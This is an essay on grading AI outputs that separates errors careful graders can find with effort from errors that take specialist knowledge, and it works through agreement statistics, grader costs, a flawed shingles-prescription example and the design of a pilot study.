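# Errors That Take Effort and Errors That Take Knowledge: Who Should Grade AI Outputs

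## What does it mean to grade an AI output, and who does it?

Grading an AI output means judging whether it is correct, or good enough for its use. The output might be an answer to a tax question, a medical report, a computer program, a mathematical proof or a translation. Language models write fluent text whether or not the content is right, so someone or something has to check it. The choice of grader matters because any careful reader can find a wrong sum, given time, but a treatment that doctors gave up two years ago looks fine to a reader who has not followed the field.

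A grade can take several forms. The simplest is right or wrong, which suits an exam question with a known answer. A grader can also score a quality such as clarity or accuracy, often on a scale from one to five, and sometimes uses a rubric, a written list of criteria with points. A grader can instead choose the better of two outputs, or mark each span (stretch of text) that contains an error and perhaps note what is wrong.

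A score of three out of five does not show where the errors are, and the better of two reports can still be badly wrong. Marking the spans of text that contain errors takes more work, but it lets someone else check which errors the grader caught and which they missed. It is also fairly rare. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks, in which people label, rate or write text for research, from 1,603 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software. In the papers from 2022 to 2025, a third of the tasks asked people to pick from fixed labels, 29% asked for a rating on a scale, 14% for a comparison, and 8% for marked spans or other structure in the text. About half of the tasks evaluated a model's output, and most of the rest built datasets.

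In *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?*, a 2024 essay on large language models (LLMs) as graders, the computer scientist Reiter ranks marking well above rating, at least when people who know the subject do the marking. Reiter ranks testing how a text affects its users above both. In one simplified test of this kind, doctors read summaries of patient data, some written by software and some by people, and decided what to do for the patient. The researchers then compared each decision with a reference answer.

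The damage a missed error does depends on what the grade is for. If the grade measures a model, the miss inflates the model's score. If a company uses the grade in training, the miss rewards the model for the error. If the grade decides whether a product is ready for release, the error reaches a customer. Grading for training has become a large business. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes firms that contract with lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade model answers. One of them, Handshake, has reached nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue from AI training, up from $550 million.

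### The four kinds of grader

Software can grade an output by running a program's tests, comparing an answer with a stored one, or verifying every step of a proof in a formal language. These checks cost almost nothing per output, but they cover only what someone could write down as a rule. For ordinary prose, researchers have long used cruder software, such as the BLEU metric, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found automatic metrics in about 95% of 3,334 papers on natural language generation (NLG) from 2020 to 2025.

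Ordinary graders are literate, careful people without special training in the subject of the output. Researchers hire them through crowdsourcing platforms or recruit students and colleagues.

A specialist has the uncommon knowledge needed to grade a given output, with or without a formal credential. Whether someone is a specialist depends on the output, so a cardiologist who reads a lease is an ordinary grader. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, give an example from a system that answers questions about scientific papers. Someone asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before they put it into service. The model developer on the research team correctly noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. The domain expert also found it incomplete, but noticed that it had the sequence of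 tests wrong too. The answer never mentioned the main early test, which had produced most of the lessons about improving the array. The developer was not careless, but nothing in the answer itself revealed the problem.

AI graders are models that read an output, usually with instructions about what to look for, and return a verdict, a score or a list of errors. Yang and colleagues found them in less than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% of papers from 2025, by which time human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the AI grader against people, so for many published results nobody has shown how well the grader worked on the task.

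### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two rates measure how well a grader finds errors. The detection rate is the share of real errors that the grader flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct passages that the grader flags as errors. Both are needed because a grader who flags everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless for telling errors from correct passages.

Computing either number requires knowing where the real errors are, and often nobody does. So researchers tend to report agreement, which is easier to measure: how often two graders reach the same verdict on the same item. Agreement and accuracy can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that a medical report has 100 passages, of which 10 contain a real error, and two ordinary graders, A and B, read all of it.

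| | Passages with a real error | Correct passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B flag it | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Only A flags it | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only B flags it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither flags it | 7 | 86 | 93 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A and B give the same verdict on 96 of the 100 passages, with both flagging 3 and both passing 93. Yet A catches only 2 of the 10 errors and B catches 3, and both miss the other seven. A wrongly flags 3 of the 90 correct passages, and B wrongly flags 2. Most of their agreement comes from these correct passages, because there are so many of them and each grader passes nearly all of them.

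Statisticians know this problem and correct for it in part. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the graders achieved. A and B each flag 5 passages in 100, so if they flagged at random they would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of them. They actually agree on 96%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. Kunilovskaya and colleagues got a similar figure, 0.585, on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, when they tested how consistently people could extract details from papers, and they noted that researchers commonly regard this as decent agreement. These measures correct for luck but not for shared blind spots, because two people who lack the same piece of knowledge will miss the same error, and every formula of this family counts that as agreement.

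Agreement becomes even more misleading if a specialist, C, joins. Suppose C flags 8 of the 10 real errors, including the three that A or B found, plus 2 correct passages that neither of them flagged. C agrees with A on 89 passages and with B on 91, fewer than A and B agree on with each other. A project that scores graders by how often they agree with their peers would therefore rank C last, even though C is the best of the three.

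Rare categories can also make agreement figures erratic. In the check by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, two people agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a paper reported its annotators' country of origin, but alpha was slightly below zero because almost no paper reported it. Real errors in a good model's output are similarly rare.

Graders can disagree often and still grade well. GDPval, a test from OpenAI, gives models tasks from 44 occupations. People who work in each occupation then compare the models' output with a professional's work, without being told which is which. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that these graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, and that an experimental AI grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The human graders often considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, and two good accountants can disagree about layout.

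### What an hour of grading costs

Prolific, a platform where researchers hire participants, requires researchers to pay at least $8 an hour and recommends $12 or more. Its *Domain Experts* page recommends $30 to $100 for people whose qualifications the company has verified, for instance by confirming a medical licence.

Job advertisements offer specialists similar or higher rates, though these vary widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a running count by the job board AITraining.jobs, covers advertisements from 7 November to 4 December 2026. The median for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90 an hour. For medicine and nursing, the median ranged from $37 on one platform to $180 on another. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, another large recruiter, gave its average as $86 an hour, with listings from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts.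 These are mostly advertised rates, and actual earnings may differ.

A degree by itself seems to earn much less. According to The Nation (2025), generalist raters who worked on Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually had a master's or doctorate, got $20 or more for the same kind of work. Companies may be paying the high rates for knowledge of a particular subject, which is probably much scarcer than general education.

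The cost of grading depends on time as well as the hourly rate, and specialist work takes a long time to judge. In GDPval, a comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model (three attempts by the model, three graders for each attempt) on 220 tasks. That makes 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of professional time to grade one model once. At an assumed $90 an hour, grading each new model would cost around $180,000.

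AI graders are cheap compared with specialists. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that having 12 academics annotate 41 papers cost about €6,300 in working time, or about €150 a paper. Using a language model to then process the main collection of 1,603 papers cost €8,300, or about €5 a paper. Extracting facts from papers is a different job from finding errors in a diagnosis, but the gap in cost helps explain why people keep trying to do without the specialist.

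Specialists' time is scarce and expensive, and models produce far more text than specialists could read. Much of that text contains nothing that needs a specialist, so the practical question is which outputs do.

### How often specialists do the grading

Researchers have mostly answered that question by habit. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite 28% as the share of surveyed studies that used domain experts. The figure comes from van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), whose *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* surveyed papers from two 2018 conferences. It refers to the 14 papers in which one to four "expert annotators" judged the output, and these annotators were not necessarily domain experts. Van der Lee and colleagues note that evaluators are often students or fellow researchers, so some may have known more about language technology than about the subject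 of the text. The share of papers that used domain experts could well have been lower than 28%.

They favoured large panels of general readers, arguing that experts bring their own opinions and predict other readers' reactions only to a limited extent. This was sensible advice for the systems of 2018. Fluency was the most common criterion in their sample, with 13 uses, compared with 3 for correctness. Ordinary readers are the right judges of whether a sentence reads well, but the advice carries over poorly to a legal memo.

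For some years, the share of evaluators using experts hardly changed. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022) surveyed practitioners and found that 25% sought out expert judges (32% of the academics and 17% of the others). *SPHERE* (2025) reviewed a tiny sample of 13 NLP papers in which users evaluated a system, and only three had recruited domain experts.

The much larger count by Kunilovskaya and colleagues does show a change. Annotators with high expertise did 19% of the tasks in papers from 2018 to 2021 and 37% in those from 2022 to 2025, while crowdsourcing fell from 47% to 25%. Most of this rise in expertise seems to come from a change in the mix of tasks, since those that called for no special knowledge fell from 59% to 32% of the total. Among the remaining tasks, where special knowledge could matter, the highly expert share rose less, from about 46% to 55%. Close to half of these tasks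 in the later period therefore went to people with partial or mixed expertise, or whose expertise the paper didn't state.

These percentages are rough. They cover all annotation, including work done to build datasets, and the "high" expertise category includes linguists and NLP researchers who label linguistic features as well as doctors and lawyers. Expertise was also one of the hardest details to extract. Two people who read the same paper agreed on the annotators' expertise only 52% of the time.

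## What separates errors that take effort from errors that take knowledge?

An effort-limited error is one that a given pool of graders would find if they spent enough time and care. A knowledge-limited error is one that the same graders would miss even with more time, because they lack the knowledge needed to recognize it. Finding knowledge-limited errors therefore calls for different graders, or for some way to give the current graders the missing knowledge.

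Both definitions depend on who is grading. A wrong drug dose may be effort-limited for pharmacists and knowledge-limited for literature students. The definitions also depend on the time budget, since a literature student with unlimited time could train as a pharmacist. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, handles a similar problem by assuming that time, cost or ability keeps novices from becoming experts before they have to decide. For grading, a sensible budget is the longest that anyone would realistically pay for, which might be an hour but would not cover years of training. The definitions also depend on which tools graders may use, especially a search engine.

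### An example: prescribing for a patient with kidney disease

Suppose someone asks an AI model how to treat shingles in a 72-year-old whose kidneys work at about a quarter of the normal rate. The answer, invented for this example, recommends two 500 mg tablets of the antiviral drug valaciclovir three times a day for seven days, or 48 tablets in all. It cites a journal article in support, suggests the vaccine Zostavax after recovery, and ends with a reminder to finish the ten-day course.

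The answer contains five errors. Two tablets three times a day for seven days makes 42 tablets, not 48. The course lasts seven days in one place and ten in another. The journal article does not exist. Zostavax left the US market in 2020, and doctors there now use a newer vaccine, Shingrix. The worst error is the dose, which is meant for people with healthy kidneys. At this patient's kidney function, the US label calls for 1,000 mg once a day, a third of the daily amount in the answer. Too much of the drug can build up and cause confusion or hallucinations.

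For a pool of ordinary graders with an hour to spend, the errors sort roughly as follows.

| Error | What reveals it | Without web access | With web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 tablets instead of 42 | Multiplying | Effort-limited | Effort-limited |
| Seven days, then ten | Comparing two passages | Effort-limited | Effort-limited |
| Non-existent article | Searching for the article | Knowledge-limited | Effort-limited |
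| Outdated vaccine | Knowing or discovering that a newer one replaced it | Knowledge-limited | Effort-limited if they check every recommendation |
| No dose reduction | Knowing or discovering that kidney disease changes the dose | Knowledge-limited | Knowledge-limited for anyone who doesn't think to ask |

For a pool of hospital pharmacists, the last two errors would probably be effort-limited even without the web.

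Graders often miss effort-limited errors too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators tended to skim and match keywords, and had difficulty detecting logical contradictions. A grader who skims could easily miss the contradiction between seven days and ten. Calling that error effort-limited means only that more care would have caught it.

### How detection grows with time

The distinction dates from 1975, when the psychologist Donald Norman and the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow called performance on a task resource-limited as long as more mental effort improves it, and data-limited once more effort makes no difference. *Course Handout* (Smith, 2003) reproduces their curve, which plots performance against effort. Too little effort achieves nothing. Past a minimum, performance jumps and then climbs. It may level off until effort reaches a second threshold, then climb again,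 and finally it flattens for good. Norman and Bobrow thought that "most processes have both data-limited and resource-limited regions".

A temporary plateau in a grader's progress does not prove that the grader lacks knowledge. Someone checking a spreadsheet may find nothing for half an hour, then notice the wrong cell after rebuilding the whole calculation.

"Data" here includes what a person brings to the task. Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, note that Norman and Bobrow separated limits in the signal from limits in memory. Their example is someone counting the roosters and hens in a barnyard. This person can choose how closely to attend, but the light and their skill at telling a rooster from a hen limit what attention can achieve. Most knowledge-limited errors resemble the lack of skill more than the poor light, because the grader can read the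 text but can't tell whether it is right. Navon and Gopher hold that such limits depend on both the task and the person, which is also why whether an error takes effort or knowledge depends on who is grading.

A simple formula, offered only as an illustration, gives a similar curve without the jumps. Suppose that a share *a* of the pool is able to recognise an error, and that each of these graders has the same chance of spotting it in every further minute of looking. The chance that a randomly chosen grader has found the error after *t* minutes is then

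*a*(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)),

where *τ* is the average time that the capable graders need. Knowledge sets the ceiling *a*, and the pace of checking sets *τ*. With *τ* = 5 minutes, the results are:

| Time spent | Effort-limited error (*a* = 0.9) | Knowledge-limited error (*a* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 57% | 3% |
| 15 minutes | 86% | 5% |
| 60 minutes | 90% | 5% |

Increasing the time from 5 to 15 minutes raises detection of the effort-limited error by 29 percentage points, but raises detection of the knowledge-limited error by less than 2 points. Beyond 15 minutes, more time can add little to detection of even the effort-limited error.

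A low detection rate at a single time doesn't show whether an error takes effort or knowledge. Suppose 90% of the pool could find an error, but only after 150 minutes on average, because it is deep in a long calculation, for example. After 5 minutes, 3% of graders have found it, the same as for the knowledge-limited error in the table. After an hour, 30% have found it, compared with 5% for the knowledge-limited error. Someone who tested graders for only five minutes might hire specialists when giving the original graders more time could have been enough.

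Psychologists have also disputed whether mental "resources" explain anything. Navon argued in 1984, in *Resources-a theoretical soup stone?*, that many effects usually attributed to limited mental resources would be just as likely without them. Minutes are a crude measure of effort, since some graders read more closely than others, but anyone can count them. For grading, time is therefore a safer way to define the two kinds of error than mental energy.

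### Effort as labour, knowledge as capital

If every error were effort-limited, a bonus for careful work should reliably improve grading. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants earned for performing well. Higher pay most often made no difference to average performance, though economists had long assumed it would help.

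Camerer and Hogarth explain this by treating effort as labour and knowledge as capital. Extra labour helps only if the worker has capital that suits the task. In one study, people heard four-digit strings and repeated them back, adding 0 or 1 to each digit. Higher pay made them work harder, as their wider pupils showed, but they already got 88% right at low pay and didn't improve. In another study, real money didn't improve people's bids in a bidding problem because the best bid was so hard to discover. A larger review that Camerer and Hogarth summarise found frequent gains from pay in detection tasks such as spotting typos, which depends almost entirely on effort, and essentially none in problem-solving.

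Extra effort can even reduce accuracy. In another study, participants were given a simple formula for predicting which students would win honours, and the formula was right 70% of the time. Those without a bonus mostly used it and got 66% right. Those with a bonus tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63% right. The difference is small, but a conscientious grader who doesn't know the subject might similarly flag correct passages because they look odd.

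None of these studies involved grading AI outputs, and pay is only an indirect way to vary effort. But they do suggest that paying graders more can't quickly give them knowledge they lack. Camerer and Hogarth think useful capital probably builds up over days or years rather than during an experiment of one to three hours.

Effort can sometimes replace knowledge. For example, the stagecoach problem asks for the cheapest route through a network of stops. Someone who knows the right method works backward from the destination and finishes quickly, but someone who doesn't can still list every route and compare the costs. Grading has many such cases, so a specialist may be faster even on errors that anyone could find. An error is knowledge-limited when no practical amount of effort can replace the missing knowledge.

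The analogy is imperfect because Camerer and Hogarth use "capital" mostly to mean skills and strategies. Experimenters usually give participants the facts they need in the instructions. A grader of the shingles answer, however, lacks the simple fact that doctors reduce this drug's dose in kidney disease.

### What a novice can check

Goldman asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. The layperson can try to follow the experts' arguments, but these contain two kinds of statement. Exoteric statements lie outside the field of expertise, and a layperson may be able to check them. Esoteric statements belong to the field, and a layperson can't tell from their own knowledge whether they are true.

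Some esoteric statements use vocabulary that the novice doesn't understand. Others, such as "Take two 500 mg tablets three times a day", are clear, but the novice still can't tell whether they are true. These are probably more dangerous for grading, because unfamiliar jargon at least shows readers that they lack expertise. Goldman's novices know that they are novices, but a grader who reads a fluent, plainly worded answer about shingles may not notice that the question needs expertise at all.

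Goldman adds that novices are badly placed to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An ordinary grader can confirm that a cited article exists and may find the sentence that the answer relies on. It is much harder for that grader to judge whether a trial in patients with healthy kidneys justifies a dose for this patient. A later reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, also treats settling the issue for oneself as extremely unpromising, given the advantage that training gives experts.

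### No settled name in AI evaluation

AI researchers use several related terms but apparently have no settled name for this distinction. The closest pair of labels comes from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which is about training models with human ratings. It classes mistakes due to "limited time, attention, or care" as a tractable problem, and people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks well as a fundamental one. The fundamental problem is mainly about the limits of human intelligence, for instance when people judge a superhuman model. The missing dose reduction is a less extreme case, since many pharmacists would catch it.

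*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) divides "oversight capacity" into the ability to understand the work (including expertise) and resources such as human labour and monitoring tools. This is almost the same as the division between knowledge and effort, but it describes an organisation that supervises AI research rather than particular errors in an output.

Work on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, often refers to a gap in capability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) represents the judge's capability as a single number, and accuracy rises with it. This is convenient for proofs, but we can't tell from one number whether a judge needs more time or more knowledge. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) comes closer to describing a knowledge limit, because it examines what an evaluator cannot tell apart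 however small the gap in capability. For example, the right dose of a drug and the wrong one look equally good to a grader who doesn't know the dosing rule.

Most lists of error types sort errors by content instead. The scheme by Martin-Boyle and colleagues has seven categories, including factual errors and omissions, and one answer can fall into several. Such lists help people describe what went wrong, but they don't show who would notice the error. The outdated vaccine and the wrong number of tablets are both factual errors, but only the outdated vaccine takes medical knowledge or a search to find.

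### Why omissions are hard to notice

The sentence about valaciclovir is grammatical, fits the sentences around it and would be correct for most patients, so a grader can't tell from the text alone that the dose reduction is missing. They have to know already what a complete answer contains.

Experiments on simpler tasks suggest that people struggle to notice that something is missing even when they know what to look for. Strayer and Drews (2007), in *Attention*, describe a visual search task in which people easily find a Q among Os but are slow to find an O among Qs, where the target is the letter without a tail. An accounting study in Camerer and Hogarth's review is a closer comparison to prescriptions. Participants saw 28 internal controls that an auditor might look for in a firm. Without performance pay, they later recognised an average of 15.8 controls on a new list but recalled only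 9.8 unaided. Pay raised recall to 12.0 and recognition only to 16.3.

Checking a statement is a bit like recognition, while noticing an omission is more like recall. If the parallel holds, a specialist who knows the dosing rule can still fail to think of it while reading, and extra effort should help specialists more with omissions than with false statements. A grader who never learned the rule can't recall it, even with extra effort.

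Omissions are also common among the most harmful errors. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI models on medical consultations and found severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Across all the models, most severe errors were failures to recommend something appropriate rather than inappropriate recommendations. In *IatroBench* (2026), which scored six models, average harm from omissions ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while average harm from wrong advice was at most 0.61. The scores came from an AI grader, Opus, which was also one of the six models.

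Models still leave things out when several of them confer. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), groups of models gave harmful answers less often than single models did, but omissions made up 60% of the harmful answers from groups, against 45% for single models. These medical studies measure how often models leave things out, but not how often a human grader would fail to notice.

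Anyone can spot some omissions by rereading the question, such as when a user asks for a drug's dose and side effects and the answer covers only the dose. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, the developer who graded the answer about the microphone array correctly saw that it lacked detail but did not know which test was missing.

### Mixed cases

With web access, many errors that would take knowledge to catch take effort instead, because graders can look up what they don't know. The ceiling *a* in the formula above then includes everyone who would think to look something up and could understand what they found. How much web access helps depends on the subject, and non-experts still get most of the science questions in GPQA wrong even when they have it.

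Suspecting an error is often harder than confirming it. One search confirms that Zostavax has left the market, but an ordinary grader has no particular reason to run that search. The grader could check every claim instead, but if a long answer contains 40 checkable claims and each takes three minutes, that takes two hours. The same error is therefore effort-limited for a grader with two hours and largely knowledge-limited for a grader with ten minutes. A doctor who remembers the change of vaccine goes straight to the sentence with the error, and anyone can do the search once the doctor has flagged it.

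Conversely, a reader may be suspicious of an answer that rests on a single article but be unable to judge whether the article supports it.

Knowledge can also be common in one population and rare in another. *JuICE* (2026) concerns cultural errors in AI-written stories, ideas and advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. In one example, a story set in Bangladesh places a character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. In another, a story uses jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where people associate it with funerals and ceremonies. An ordinary person from the right country has the specialist knowledge needed to notice these errors, which a professor from elsewhere may lack.

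The researchers recruited 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. Two of them and two AI judges marked errors in each of 1,050 responses, and the researchers kept only the errors that human validators accepted. They then tested a range of AI judges against the resulting 7,470 errors. The best judge reached an F1 score of 0.51 out of a maximum of 1, where F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The six best judges detected 38% to 69% of factual inaccuracies about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of cases of missing cultural context. AI graders therefore show the same weakness with omissions as the models that write the answers.

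Looking things up hardly helped. When the researchers adapted an existing method that checks individual claims against outside sources, it scored an F1 of 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. The coffee shop story shows why, since it makes no claim that a search could refute. But *JuICE* compares local people with AI judges, not with human outsiders, so it doesn't show how much a careful reader from another country would catch.

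The AI judges missed some errors for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. When the researchers gave one model, Gemma 4, definitions and examples of the error types, it detected 6.8 percentage points more of the subtler errors and 4.5 points more of the plainer ones. A definition of "missing context" contains no facts about Bangladesh, so the model presumably already had some of the knowledge it needed and had failed to apply it.

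The native speakers may have had a similar problem. Subtler errors made up 70% of what they marked in English responses for the United States, but only 36% in Bengali responses for Bangladesh, which contained many obvious language mistakes. *JuICE* suggests that these mistakes may have drawn attention away from the subtler ones. If so, some cultural errors took effort to find even for people who had the knowledge to recognize them.

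## How can one measure which kind of error graders are missing?

An organisation can run a pilot study in which it gives graders texts with known errors and varies the graders' time, tools and expertise one at a time. If ordinary graders find more errors when they get more time or better pay, they were missing errors for lack of effort. If time and pay make no difference and only specialists find the errors, the ordinary graders lacked the knowledge to find them.

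### Collecting errors to test with

The organisers can collect errors from real outputs or plant their own. Real errors are more representative, but somebody has to find them first, so the ones that everybody misses never enter the collection. Planting avoids this problem, but planted errors can look artificial.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) created realistic errors by altering sentences from research reports that AI agents had written. The changes imitated failures they had seen in real reports, such as invented references, reversed causes and missing qualifiers. This took little expertise, because they only had to confirm that each change had made the sentence wrong, whereas checking an unaltered claim can take hours. They hid these sentences in the graders' batches, along with some claims they knew to be correct. These known items made up a quarter of each batch,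 and four in five of them were errors. A pilot needs a larger share of correct passages to measure false alarms well.

Graders can also reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) therefore collects flawed solutions with notes on the specific error in each. The solutions cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an artificial language that very few people know. For some, the researchers prompted models to introduce a flaw, and experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote the result. With such notes, a pilot can count a rejection as correct only if the grader marks the right passage and says roughly what is wrong with it.

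The set should include errors that anyone can see, because even strong models make them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people can answer with common sense or ordinary eyesight. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the average for these five models fell to 86% when a model had to get every variant right on every try.

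Those failures look more like lapses than ignorance, since the same five models could solve every family when allowed several tries. Visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, is a partial exception, because extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often models slip in everyday use. Still, the results show that a pilot made up only of obscure medical errors would leave out a kind of mistake that ordinary graders are well placed to catch.

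Lists of error types help the organisers cover the range of possible errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues derived 20 error patterns from 68 answers to questions about scientific papers, working with scientists who had written the papers. The patterns include fabricated citations, invented technical terms and failures to combine findings from several papers. Ten other scientists then graded answers about their own papers. On their own, they noticed incorrect and incomplete answers. The list seemed to help them notice subtler fabrications and citation errors that they had overlooked.

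People who grade answers about their own papers rarely lack the relevant knowledge, so they probably missed many of these errors for lack of effort. But the study had no comparison group, and rereading without the checklist might have helped as much. A pilot could test this by giving half of its graders a checklist and asking the other half just to reread.

### Changing one condition at a time

A small pilot on medical answers like the one about shingles could run as follows.

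1. Prepare five long answers that contain 20 known errors between them. Specialists confirm the errors and check the rest of the text, because otherwise a grader who finds a real error that the organisers missed would get a false alarm.
2. Recruit ordinary graders and specialists, and give everyone a short test of the subject.
3. Assign the ordinary graders at random to three groups. One gets 10 minutes per answer without the web, another gets 40 minutes without it, and another gets 40 minutes with it. The specialists get 10 minutes without the web.
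4. Ask everyone to mark each error and describe it in a few words.
5. Calculate the detection rate for each error in each group, and the false-alarm rate for each group.

Each comparison between neighbouring conditions then changes one thing. The two ordinary groups without the web differ only in time, and the two groups with 40 minutes differ only in web access. Ordinary graders and specialists with 10 minutes each differ in expertise, although they may also differ in other ways. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

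| Error | Ordinary, 10 min | Ordinary, 40 min | Ordinary, 40 min and web | Specialist, 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of tablets | 35% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Outdated vaccine | 5% | 6% | 40% | 80% |
| No dose reduction | 3% | 4% | 10% | 60% |

Ordinary graders catch the wrong number of tablets more than twice as often when they have more time, so that error is effort-limited for them. They rarely find the outdated vaccine without the web, however long they look, but many find it with a search engine. Neither more time nor the web helps them much with the missing dose reduction, which specialists find far more often in a quarter of the time.

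Averaging across the three errors would hide these differences. For ordinary graders without the web, the average detection rate doubles from 14% in 10 minutes to 28% in 40 minutes, even though the extra time barely helps them find the two errors that could hurt the patient most.

It's easier to draw conclusions from a gain than from the lack of one. If a bonus for each error raises detection, the graders had been holding back effort. If the bonus has no effect, they may lack knowledge, or they may already have been trying as hard as they could, like the participants who repeated digit strings in Camerer and Hogarth's review. Similarly, detection can level off between two time limits and rise again later, so it's worth giving a few graders a third, much longer limit.

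One more condition separates graders who never suspect an error from those who can't judge it. After the graders finish, the organisers point to a few passages, some wrong and some correct, and ask about each one. If a grader now looks up Zostavax and rejects the advice, they missed the error earlier only because they had no reason to suspect it.

### How many graders and errors a pilot needs

The number depends mostly on how large a difference the organisers want to detect. If the true detection rates in two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation for the number of judgments needed in each group is

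*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A judgment is one grader's attempt at one error.

| Detection rates to tell apart | Judgments per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 40 |
| 30% and 45% | 160 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |

These numbers are too low in practice because the formula assumes judgments are independent. If one grader is careful and another careless, 20 judgments from each provide less information than 40 from different people. With 20 errors per grader and a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgments, the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Distinguishing 30% from 45% then requires about 460 judgments, or 24 graders, per group.

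Four groups of 24 would cost about $4,000 in grading pay, at $12 an hour for ordinary graders and $90 for specialists. Preparing and checking the errors would cost extra. This is small compared with the cost of hiring the wrong graders for a large project.

More graders can't make up for too few errors, though. If the set contains only two outdated treatments and one of them was in the news, the result is weak evidence about outdated treatments in general. Twenty errors are enough for an overall comparison, but to draw separate conclusions about arithmetic slips and outdated treatments, a project should have perhaps 20 of each.

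### What can distort the result

Putting many errors into one answer saves time but can change what graders notice. Radiologists who have found one abnormality can miss another in the same image, and *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* reviews this problem. The native speakers in *JuICE* may have missed subtle cultural errors for a similar reason. Graders who know that a text contains planted errors probably also read it more suspiciously than they would in ordinary work, so a pilot's detection rates are likely to be too high. The differences between groups should be more reliable than the rates.

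Some graders given 40 minutes will stop after 12, so the organisers should record how long each person works. They should also find out whether anyone used an AI chatbot, since the results for the group "without the web" would be misleading if its members had consulted one.

The hardest problem is that specialists differ from ordinary graders in more than knowledge. They often earn more and may read technical text more patiently. One remedy is to have doctors and tax lawyers each grade both medical and tax answers. If doctors do better on the medical answers and lawyers on the tax answers, general carefulness can't explain the pattern.

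*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) shows what happens when knowledge, care and recruitment all vary together. Hartmann asked 73 people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Each participant read a 250-word explanation of the categories and then labelled 48 comments. This is a labelling task rather than a search for errors in AI outputs, but it raises the same question about who should do the work.

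| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who declared expertise in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowd workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

The self-declared experts did no better than the other crowd workers, but this may be because the two groups hardly differed in expertise, not because expertise is useless. Hartmann recruited both groups through Prolific, where people could declare skills in "English language", a category that a good writer could tick without having studied linguistics. Hartmann thinks this vague category is the likelier explanation, but the pool was too small to require a linguistics degree.

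The students' advantage is hard to interpret too. They had studied the subject, and two had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. They may also have taken more care, since they were recruited locally rather than through an anonymous platform. Hartmann mentions inattentiveness among the crowd workers. Native fluency apparently doesn't explain the advantage, because the crowd workers were native speakers and nearly all of the students were not.

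Hartmann also tried to select the more attentive people by dropping those who scored below chance on comments that required opening the original Reddit thread, then keeping the more accurate half of the rest. The remaining 20 people, 18 of them crowd workers, averaged 78.5%. But keeping the most accurate people raises the average whether they were more careful or knew more, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

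There were only seven students, and their 12-point lead over the crowd workers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Some of the mistakes may also have been reasonable answers. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants treated them as generic. Accepting that answer on the three affected comments would have raised the selected group's average to 79.7%. Giving everyone a short linguistics test before the task, and recruiting and paying them all the same way, would have measured the value of knowledge much better.

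### GPQA: time and the web without the expertise

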